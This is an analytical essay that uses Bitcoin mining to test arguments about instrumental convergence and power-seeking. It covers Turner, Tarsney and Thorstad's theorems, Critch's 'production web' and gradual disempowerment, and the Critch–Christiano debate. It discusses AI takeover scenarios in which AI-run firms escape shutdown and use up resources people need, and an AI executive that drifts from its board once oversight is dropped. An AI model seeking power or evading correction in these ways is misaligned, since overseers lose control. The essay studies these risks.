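Gallow also starts from randomly chosen desires, but seems to reach the opposite result. Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two courses of action. At the fork, this is true of the left-hand end state and any single end state on the right. But the agent at the fork is choosing between the one end state on the left and the group of three on the right.

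A reader who commented on Gallow's draft argued that, in a realistic world, most random goals would lead an agent to gather technology and resources early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that there are more plans of that kind, which counts in their favour, but they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow couldn't tell which effect would be larger. The reader answered that any two complete plans may be equally likely to win, yet nearly all the winning plans could begin with "improve technology". The reader also proposed a world without chance, where every path has the same number of actions and improving technology makes each later action ten times as strong. Neither of Gallow's effects applies in that world, and technology would still be useful for most goals because it gives the agent more control.

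The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Gallow finds that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, or lead to more choices later. The last of these is the three-in-four result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a preference for resources or survival. For example, an agent might be able to either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and get the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices than stopping does, so a preference for more choices would favour playing, even though it risks death.

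The count also depends on how one divides up the end states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The fork's left-hand end state can likewise be replaced with nine that differ only in how many sheep a program has counted. Nine of the twelve end states are then on the left, and all twelve are equally likely to be best, so going left is optimal three times in four. If agents behaved this way, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If agents instead valued the nine states alike because they were nearly the same, the states' rewards would not be independent, and one could not draw conclusions about shutdown just by counting states.

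The counting argument therefore needs some reason to think that the agent would care about the differences between the states. Resources may provide one, because the same electricity can smelt aluminium, run a hospital or mine bitcoin, and few goals would rank these uses equally. But the theorem does not include this fact about electricity.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have valued robbing or blackmailing her instead. The person isn't likely to commit such a crime just because there are many of them and only one way of helping. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but reply that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward power in a harmful way. Tarsney uses random goals only to represent ignorance, and doesn't claim that the goals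 of real AI systems will be anything like random. How AI models behave when they have a chance to take extra resources is probably better evidence about their goals than any count of possible goals.

### When an agent will choose more power

Tarsney thinks there is something right in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and tries to state it with fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are random, under three conditions:

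- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- No assignment is ruled out in advance.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A position in the tree makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney treats a position as more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and proves a different result for each of four ways of defining "wider".

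| What makes position A more powerful than position B | What the random agent does |
| --- | --- |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to choose A |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers once some outcomes have swapped places, and others | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction once some outcomes have swapped places | More likely to choose A |

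Suppose B leaves the agent with a one-in-three chance of each of three outcomes, while A lets it shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all three equally, it is better off with A. It would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get A.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's range in every direction, because they help with whatever it tries to do, but admits that this assumption requires "quite a bit of idealization". In cryptocurrency mining, it fits coins and grid connections much better than specialised chips.

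This also partly answers Gallow, who says that one can define power so that its usefulness is trivially true. Gallow compares power in this sense to birthday candles, which are also worth having if they cost nothing. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary, but they apply to agents that must take a risk to gain power, and they support more specific claims, for example that survival and information are convergent goals.

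The ranking has gaps, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could work. Suppose there are three outcomes. Position A lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving an even chance of the other two. Position B lets it choose one outcome to raise to a 60% chance, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and hates the third can expect a utility of 1 from A and 0.8 from B. An agent that likes only one can expect 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B. Nobody can say which position a random agent will probably choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

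The gaps matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because most agents would find that attractive. But miners operate in a world with many actors, where even the strongest can't hope for such power and trying to get it is risky. Tarsney concludes that in such a world, convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

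Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Miners, by contrast, split a fixed pot, so one miner's larger share comes at the expense of the others.

### How much power an agent would pursue

Thorstad's 2026 paper divides Bostrom's thesis into claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Most people want to be paid for their work, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, and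 hardly anyone tries to rule the world. People have other values that limit what they will do for money or power, and Thorstad sees no proof that AI systems would lack such limits.

A common reply is that AI systems will have misaligned goals, meaning goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but wouldn't take over the world for it. As evidence that AI systems understand such limits, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it has the means to act.

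Tarsney doesn't defend the full argument for catastrophe either, but writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Much of the disagreement is about how strong the case must be to justify precautions.

Mining falls between the extremes that Thorstad describes. It uses half a percent of the world's electricity, which is far more than most agents ever try to get but far less than it would take to disempower humanity. Explaining this much resource use by an agent's goals requires a claim stronger than Goal Pursuit but much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. None of the theorems provides such a claim, because they concern which option an agent prefers, not how many resources it ends up with.

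### Whether resource acquisition requires such an agent

If these arguments work, they show that goal-directed agency is enough, in the right conditions, to make resource-seeking likely. They don't show that agency is necessary, because they all start with an agent. A case of resource acquisition without a power-seeking agent would count only against the claim that agency is necessary.

None of the authors discussed here makes that claim. Omohundro describes what goal-seeking systems will do, and Bostrom what intelligent agents are likely to pursue. Turner and colleagues say they have proved "sufficient conditions", and compare their subject to convergent evolution, in which flight evolved several times without anyone aiming at it. Tarsney notes that many, but by no means all, worries about catastrophic AI risk concern agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026)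 goes further and rejects the stronger claim. Its routes to catastrophe include competition between developers and failures within organisations, and it points out that a single rogue AI can't represent them all.

People can still rely on the stronger claim, that runaway resource use requires an agent that seeks it, without stating it. Turner suspects that power-seeking is why capable goal-directed agents are dangerous by default, and hopes that understanding it will help researchers judge more benign alternatives to such agents. That hope is reasonable, but anyone who concluded that systems without goals of their own could never cause runaway resource use would be relying on the stronger claim.

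One can also reason backwards from growth to an agent. A comment under Turner's informal account suggests that when an agent moves towards positions of greater power, this is evidence of its intelligence. Such evidence is weaker the more often the same thing happens for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a 10% chance that a resource-seeking agent is behind some industry, and that such an agent would produce rapid growth 80% of the time. If rapid growth happened only 1% of the time without such an agent, seeing it would raise the 10% to about 90%. If it happened 40% of the time without one, the figure would rise only to about 18%. Cases like mining can weaken this inference without refuting anything that Omohundro or Bostrom wrote.

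Miners are goal-directed, so mining could at most refute the claim that someone has to seek power or aim at the total electricity use. Instrumental convergence helps explain mining, since money is useful for so many goals that somebody is always willing to join. But it doesn't explain why miners together use so much more electricity than a single owner would. Explaining that difference requires competition, and perhaps what some researchers call an agent-agnostic process, one whose course depends little on which agents carry out its steps.

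## The view that competition and selection are enough

In 2010 hobbyists could mine bitcoin on home computers. Firms with warehouses full of specialised machines now do most of the mining, and it uses far more electricity. Because the people mining have changed, the motives of particular miners can't fully explain this growth. Some researchers think that competition can drive up total resource use in this way whoever takes part, and that selection, the survival of some participants over others, can replace much of their planning.

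### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch names processes of this kind and illustrates them with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since people at the front tend to choose the route and people at the back tend to follow, but they can swap places and the group still gets to the restaurant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that in such cases roles like producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than facts about particular agents do.

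Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, is a simple control loop that turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm. In an economy, the loop is competition. Firms that produce slowly lose business to firms that produce quickly, so production speeds up no matter who owns or runs the firms.

Critch's main illustration is a story he calls the production web. Tech companies sell software that can manage a business, and firms that use it make more profitable decisions, so their competitors have to adopt it too. Soon software and robots run most companies, which trade with each other and can operate without human workers. People enjoy the cheap goods and can't point to any harm that would let a court stop the companies. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival,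 they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells four versions of this story, changing who does what. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Banks either fall behind or automate themselves. In the fastest version, AI-run organisations that trade in a digital currency begin covering the planet with factories in the second year. All four versions end the same way because each involves competition to produce more.

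Critch says the same catastrophe can be described as many agents destroying humanity together, each playing a significant part, or as competitive pressure gradually pushing humans out. He regards these descriptions as complementary, like the chemistry and the biology of a human body. Focusing on the agents suggests giving each AI system a strong preference against harming people, while focusing on the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure or finding ways for companies to cooperate. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and probably necessary. He considers some agent-agnostic processes good, and he prefers not to treat them as agents, although he offers an informal test for readers who want to.

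A story is weak evidence that an outcome is likely, even if it shows that the outcome is conceivable. One reviewer considered the post among the most important ever written on AI risk, but wasn't convinced that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to being served by machines. Another reviewer thought that the biggest problems come from agents and that the post was therefore a distraction.

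### How well mining fits the description

Mining is a real process with most of the features Critch describes. It does not depend on who the miners are, because the puzzle is the same for everyone. A valid block from a hobbyist counts as much as one from a listed company, and a machine earns the same coins after it changes owners.

This process is also fairly robust. Suppose a fifth of the network's machines switch off just after a difficulty adjustment. Blocks now take 12.5 minutes on average instead of ten, so the next adjustment comes after about 17 and a half days instead of 14. Until then, the remaining machines earn the same as before. Then the difficulty falls by 20%, the remaining miners share the full 450 coins a day, and each machine earns 25% more. If mining was barely profitable before, it is now clearly profitable. Owners may turn old machines back on, newcomers may buy new ones,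 and the extra income disappears as the hash rate recovers.

The difficulty adjustment restores the number of coins within weeks, without anyone deciding to do so. People then restore the hash rate, which can take many months.

Mining returns to its old level because miners compete for a fixed total, and the total is fixed by the difficulty adjustment, a rule that people wrote and that thousands of computers apply. If the difficulty never changed, each guess would have the same chance of winning however many other miners there were. When some miners left, blocks would arrive more slowly and the remaining miners would earn no more than before, so, at the same coin price, nobody would have a new reason to join.

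Mining therefore doesn't depend on who the miners are, but it still needs people in other roles. Someone has to buy the coins, and the people who run nodes have to keep using the same rules. Individual buyers are as replaceable as individual miners, but new miners couldn't keep mining going if nobody wanted bitcoin.

Mining also differs from the production web because the value of the reward limits spending in the long run. In Critch's story, companies use what they produce to produce more, and there is no similar limit. Mining therefore supports the claim that a process can continue regardless of who takes part, but gives much less support to the claim that such a process would expand until it had used up the farmland and the oxygen.

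Mining and the production web both fit the third reading of "without a power-seeking agent", in which agents have goals but none of them aims at the total. The production web doesn't clearly fit the second reading, in which nobody seeks power, because some of its companies fortify their territory against rivals.

### How little planning the participants need

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that a good deal about firms could be explained without assuming that they maximise profit. His paper, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, starts from the fact that firms don't know what their choices will bring. Some cover their costs and survive, and others don't, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has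 them can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller chose that road for its petrol stations. Alchian thought that real firms don't just act at random but also imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error, which takes a goal but not much foresight.

To apply the idea to mining, suppose miners share a reward of $1,000 a day equally, and each machine costs $10 a day to run. One new miner arrives every day with one machine and $200 in savings. The miners never calculate anything. They keep their machines on and leave when they run out of money.

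With fewer than 100 machines, every miner makes a profit, so nobody leaves and the number grows. Above 100, every miner loses money, but the number can still hold steady at 120. Each machine then earns $8.33 a day and costs $10, so a newcomer's $200 lasts 120 days, and one miner goes broke each day as another arrives. Together the miners spend $1,200 a day, which is the whole reward plus the latest newcomer's $200.

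Small miners who calculated their returns would stop at about 100 machines, and a single owner would run only one. In this example, planning reduces the electricity that mining uses, which gives some support to the second reading. Miners who want only this month's income, and who aren't good at getting it, can create as much demand as ambitious ones.

The example doesn't support the first reading, in which there are no goal-directed agents at all, because it assumes that new miners keep arriving. Real people start mining because they hope to make money, and without that hope nobody would replace the miners who went broke. Alchian's account has the same gap, because competition can weed out firms without any foresight on their part, but people still have to found new ones.

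In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran a well-known market experiment with computer programs instead of human traders. The market was a double auction, where buyers can make bids and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. They gave each buyer a value for the item and each seller a cost. Some programs chose prices completely at random. Others chose at random within limits, so that a buyer never offered more than the item's value and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

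Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $2, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If the $4 buyer instead trades with the $2 seller, and the $10 buyer with the $5 seller, no profitable trade is left and the total gain is only $7, an efficiency of 64%. In Gode and Sunder's markets, the random traders with limits came "close to 100 percent". They concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) reached a similar result for an economy with two goods.

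The limits are the weak point. Gode and Sunder described them as a budget constraint that the market imposes, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that a budget depends on how much money a buyer has. Someone with $50 can pay $50 for an item worth $10 to them, and the people who run the market can't prevent this because they don't know what the item is worth to each buyer. A program that never makes such a bid is avoiding losses, which is a minimal form of rational behaviour. The programs without limits did not reach efficient results, so the behaviour mattered as well as the market. Prices didn't settle either. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with the random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that had a simple way of learning from past bids.

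The result also depends on Gode and Sunder's rule that all outstanding bids and offers were cancelled after each trade, so everyone had to bid again. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops this rule and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency, while learning helps a great deal. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder 2022) makes the more moderate claim that some important market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are and others don't.

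Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right about the limits. The miners in the example above have a real budget, since they have to stop when they can't pay for electricity, but that budget doesn't prevent them from wasting their savings. The experiment still shows that a market can produce good results when its traders don't plan. But it's only indirect evidence about resource acquisition, because it measures how well traders distribute goods, while the question about mining is how much of a resource the participants use.

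Trees are a better example of the first reading. A hectare of forest receives a fixed amount of sunlight, much like the daily reward in mining. A tree slightly taller than its neighbours gets more of that light and can produce more seeds, and if the extra height is heritable, later generations will be taller. This continues until the light gained from another metre of trunk no longer makes up for the wood and water it requires. The tallest coast redwoods are over 110 metres high. If every tree in the forest were a tenth as tall, together they could collect about the same light with far less wood.

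Trees don't plan any of this. Many plants grow upwards faster when the light around them changes in a way that indicates neighbouring leaves, but they don't select that response by predicting what it will achieve. New competitors also arrive without anyone seeking a profit, because natural selection has led trees to make seeds. Apple growers, by contrast, can plan for the whole orchard. They want fruit, not tall trunks, so they often graft their trees onto roots that keep them small. An orchard of small trees is like the single miner with a laptop, although the grower also has to keep taller plants out.

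The trees show that competition can build up large stocks of material without a goal-directed agent. But this takes many generations and happens only because living things reproduce. Where participants don't reproduce, as in mining, something else has to bring in new ones, and so far that has been people who want money.

### Moloch and structural risk

Critch relates his own ideas to earlier ones, including *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer is Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, which is a poetic way of saying that no person does. When competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value, those who give it up win, and the others have to do the same or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost what they valued.

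Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's policy term "structural risk" covers some of the same ground. It refers to risks that come from the situation people are in, as distinct from accidents and deliberate misuse. Critch illustrates this with two countries that deter each other with threats of total retaliation. A faulty warning system starts a war that kills everyone, whether computers or human officers give the order. The accident is fatal only because each side has based its safety on threats. Critch finds structural risk close to his own idea, except that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to what keeps such situations going. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates two features that people often treat as one. A harm may come from the interaction of several parties, so that nobody can trace it to one of them, and it may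 also come about through feedback and cascading failures. Mining clearly has the first feature, and it also has feedback, though mostly of a stabilizing kind.

### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument that competition could cause people to lose control over society. They argue that steady improvements in AI could bring this about "without any coordinated power-seeking".

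They begin with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another, which they consider easier to overlook, is that these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse an order.

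AI could remove institutions' need for human work. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to lose their positions to people who don't. Once institutions can manage without human work, they have less reason to look after human interests. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

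Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might not step in if the economy stopped serving people, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Even a successful intervention could cause problems. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people will rely on a state that no longer depends on them, rather than on the companies.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable while most economic activity goes into things like huge computing facilities that serve no human purpose. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use these resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system followed its own instructions.

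This argument fits the third reading but not the second. Kulveit and colleagues say that no AI system has to scheme for power, but they describe companies that lobby against regulation to protect their profits and states that compete for strategic advantage. Many of the humans in their account want power, even though they don't want the outcome.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow them down. They describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, while history suggests that people would organise, fight back and change the direction of the technology. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. The criticism is fair to the general picture, although Kulveit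 and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might backfire. Mining is at least one example of a competitive process with strong feedback in both directions.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* questions a different step, arguing that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, handing more decisions to AI wouldn't by itself be disempowerment. Readers who discussed the paper online raised a more specific problem. Companies have owners, who should become rich if AI makes the companies rich. One reader therefore thought power was more likely to end up with a small group of people than with nobody, and asked how the shareholders were supposed to have lost their money.

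### Where the unwanted resources go

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had put much the same question to Critch in 2021. He argued that if each company's AI does what its owners want, the company will still automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its competitors, but the owners can then decide what to do with the proceeds. They presumably want to eat and breathe, so if food and oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano asked Critch to identify the decision by which such a company uses resources against its owners' interests. If there was one, he thought, the AI wasn't doing what its owners wanted, and the story was about misaligned AI.

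Critch answered with a story about a company's board and its AI chief executive. They meet regularly at first so that the board can correct the AI's course, but the meetings slow the company down, and competitors who hold fewer of them get ahead. The AI warns the board that without the meetings its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on without them. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch described the result as a bargaining failure between companies whose AI systems were each good enough for their owners to keep using.

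Christiano didn't accept that these systems were aligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of the problem that alignment research tries to solve. The disagreement is partly about words, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. But they also disagreed about how much a company would lose by staying loyal to its owners, and Christiano thought it would lose very little.

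Mining is an answer to Christiano's question that requires no disloyalty. A mining company that buys another machine is doing what its owners want, given what other miners do. With 1,000 equal miners and a reward of $27 million a day, the owners together keep about $27,000 a day and spend the rest competing for the reward. They would all prefer that everyone spend less, but even perfectly loyal managers would spend the same amount.

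Although the owners fail to keep most of the prize, they don't have to lose anything they already had, because they can sell their machines or never buy any. Mining therefore doesn't show how owners could lose everything. For that to happen, they would have to be in a contest they couldn't leave, such as an arms race, or the companies would have to damage something everyone needs.

Clean air is an example. Suppose 1,000 companies can each pollute the air in a way that earns its owners $1 million but causes $10 million of damage, spread equally over the owners of all the companies. The damage to a company's own owners is only $10,000, so a loyal manager goes ahead. When all the companies do it, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $10 million, even though each company's decision served its own owners.

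The obvious remedy is an agreement or a law, and much of the dispute is about whether people would manage to make one. Another participant in the discussion argued that they would if AI advisers were honest, because a few governments control a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry, have so far avoided nuclear war, and would have good reason to act if their advisers told them that everyone was about to die. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, by giving up control of their technology, at 10% or more. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. These are personal estimates, and the discussion produced no evidence that would settle the matter. Cooperation seems more likely when the danger is sudden and obvious than when it builds up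 slowly, as climate change has.

Critch also made a stronger claim, that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those that care about other things, because they spend nothing on anything else. Christiano replied that this advantage takes effect very slowly. He estimated that if most people save 99% of their income and someone saves only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is only about 31%. Taxes could easily cancel out the advantage. Critch thought the advantage would be larger early on, while AI was spreading, partly because organisations with other values would copy or invest in the fastest-growing ones. Christiano asked why those would be ahead in the first place, and didn't get an answer that satisfied him.

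The weaker claim holds up better. Competition can make loyal companies use large amounts of resources on something none of their owners wanted, as long as there is a prize to compete for or a shared resource to use up, and no agreement limits them. The stronger claim, that competition favours organisations devoted to acquiring resources, is more doubtful. If Critch is right about it, selection explains where power-seeking agents come from, but this isn't resource acquisition without them, because an organisation that gathers resources with no particular use in mind is a clear example of a power-seeker.

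## The view that there is an agent after all, either the network or the miners

Some people think an agent does drive the growth of Bitcoin mining, but they disagree about which one. Some describe the network itself as something like an organism or a simple AI, with miners working for it. Others regard the network as only software and say the agents are the people who mine bitcoin, buy it or wrote its rules.

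### Bitcoin as a form of life

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented the method that Bitcoin uses to make one fingerprint of all the transactions in a block. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, Merkle (2016) calls Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life". He writes that it lives on the internet and survives by providing a service that people will pay for and by paying people to keep it alive. Anyone can run a copy of its code, and Merkle thinks it would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet. He thinks the only realistic way to kill it is to make its service so obsolete that nobody wants it, because it would then have no money to pay anyone and would starve.

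Merkle was trying to explain to non-technical readers why programmers found Bitcoin exciting, and most of the paper is about a new form of democracy. His description is partly right about how mining keeps going, since a network that can pay strangers doesn't need to own any machines. The software can keep issuing coins to miners at least until the subsidy ends in the next century. But if buyers lost interest, miners would still get 3.125 coins for each block and be unable to pay their power bills with them. Bitcoin's ability to sustain mining therefore depends on people outside the software.

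Merkle also writes that Bitcoin can't be changed. In *What Satoshi Did*, Bailey and Warmke instead compare it to a natural language such as English, which has no one in charge but changes when enough people use words in new ways. Bitcoin's rules change when enough people run different software. Unlike English, Bitcoin had a designer, who stopped taking part in December 2010. Bailey and Warmke therefore call it "feral", like the mustangs of the Americas, whose ancestors were tame.

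Being alive wouldn't make Bitcoin a goal-directed agent. A redwood is alive, but it doesn't choose to grow because of what growing will achieve. Bitcoin also pays miners a set number of coins, and halves that subsidy every four years, no matter how likely an attack seems. If it were managing its own survival, one would expect it to pay more when an attack seemed likely and less when it was safe.

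### The reward rule as a goal

In *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?*, which Infoshare republished in 2019, Trent McConaghy draws on Merkle's description and Bostrom's paperclip story to say that Bitcoin can be seen as a life form or "a super-stupid AI". He reads its reward rule as an instruction to "maximize security, by maximizing hash rate, by maximizing electricity usage", and thinks Nakamoto almost certainly didn't intend the result. He compares this to AI software he used to build for designing electronic circuits. It would produce a circuit with loose wires, and when he added a rule against them, it would produce one with enough current to destroy itself. If he is right, mining is an early example of an artificial system pursuing a badly chosen goal, so it isn't an example of resource acquisition without an agent.

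McConaghy, in *Token Engineering Pt III*, gives a formula for the reward that a miner can expect from each block:

expected reward ∝ hᵢ × T

Here hᵢ is the miner's hash rate and T is the number of coins per block. The formula is roughly right for a small miner if everyone else's hash rate stays the same, but it leaves out the network's total hash rate, H. Aronoff gives a miner's chance of winning a block as hᵢ/H, so the expected reward is T × hᵢ/H. A miner with 1% of the network's hash rate that doubles its machines gets about 1.98% of the coins.

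The miners' expected rewards add up to T, however large H is. Bitcoin has no rule that rewards a higher H. Such a rule would have to create more coins when H rose, for example by paying a fixed amount per guess.

The software regulates the time between blocks, which it can do at any hash rate as long as the difficulty matches. If anything, the difficulty adjustment discourages growth by making each guess earn less.

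The closest thing to a reward for more work is the rule that nodes follow the branch of the ledger that took the most work to produce. This gives miners a reason to work on the same branch as everyone else, but it doesn't pay them extra for making that branch longer or harder to overtake than it needs to be. McConaghy is right that the reward is meant to keep the ledger secure, and that more computing power usually makes it more secure. But the software doesn't measure how secure the ledger is, and it can't offer more coins when security is low.

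In *Token engineering Pt II*, McConaghy also compares the block reward to the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm, the score that determines which candidates survive. The comparison fits individual miners better than the network. A miner gains by outgrowing its neighbours, like a tree competing for light, but the group gains nothing when they all grow.

In both essays on Bitcoin's objective, McConaghy mentions that Bitcoin was on track to use more electricity than the United States by July 2019. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. If miners paid five cents a kilowatt-hour and spent 60% of their income on electricity, they would have needed an income of about $333 billion a year to buy that much. They were earning 657,000 new coins a year at the time, so each coin would have had to be worth about $507,000, when it was actually worth around $10,000. Even in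 December 2025, the Cambridge Centre's estimate of mining's electricity use was less than a twentieth of American use. The value of the reward was limiting mining all along. The forecast would make sense if Bitcoin were instead an optimiser that kept growing until something stopped it.

### Testing the network for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a fairly generous test: something counts as an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. The network could pass this test with a modest objective, since assuming that it is trying to produce a block every ten minutes predicts nearly every change in difficulty. But if it were trying to use as much electricity as possible, there would be no reason to expect it to halve its payments to miners, which it has done four times. Assuming that miners want money is a better way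 to predict electricity use, because it explains why they switch machines off as well as why they buy them.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter criterion, that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%. The mouse is an agent because, if someone swapped the cheese's two probabilities and gave it time to learn this, it would start going left. A rock blocking a water pipe is not an agent, because it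 would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. So the thermostat fails the test by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

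Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment is much like the thermostat. Suppose, unrealistically, that miners liked hard puzzles so much that raising the difficulty made blocks arrive faster. The software would keep raising the difficulty, and blocks would arrive faster and faster. The adjustment therefore fails the test even for the objective that suits it best, keeping the block rate steady.

One can test in the same way whether the network is trying to use electricity. If manufacturers started selling chips that used a hundredth of the energy per guess, a network with that goal would have a reason to respond. The software would behave as before, because it works only from timestamps.

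The network has a stronger claim to being an agent if one includes the people who maintain it. If the difficulty adjustment started making matters worse, developers would write a correction and node operators would install it. This larger system adapts, so it may count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion. But it adapts because people want to keep making payments and want their coins to keep their value, and neither goal requires them to want more electricity use.

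Critch's informal definition is easier to satisfy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he says that one could call a process an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and if it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. Bitcoin meets both conditions. It includes only part of what each miner does, and it keeps working when any one miner quits. But the English language seems to meet them too, and neither condition requires a goal. Critch recommends against using the definition because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. That seems right for mining as well, since calling the network an agent in this sense doesn't help us predict how much electricity it will use.

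The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents, but on their account robustness is not enough. Roughly, a group agent has to form something like beliefs and goals, keep them reasonably consistent, and act on them. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the three directors of a mining company vote on whether the coin price will rise, whether a rise would justify buying machines, and whether to buy them.

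| | The price will rise | A rise would justify buying | Buy machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for buying and a majority also votes not to buy. To act sensibly, the company needs a way to settle such conflicts, and its final position may not match a simple count of its directors' votes. This is one reason for treating the company as an agent in its own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that group agency and AI both involve non-human, goal-directed agents.

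When miners find two valid blocks at about the same time, Bitcoin's most-work rule eventually leads all the nodes to the same ledger. One could call this a shared belief about who owns which coins. But unlike a mining company, the network has no procedure for adopting a goal or comparing ways to achieve it, and it has nobody who can sign a power contract or make a promise on its behalf.

### Mining companies and their ambitions

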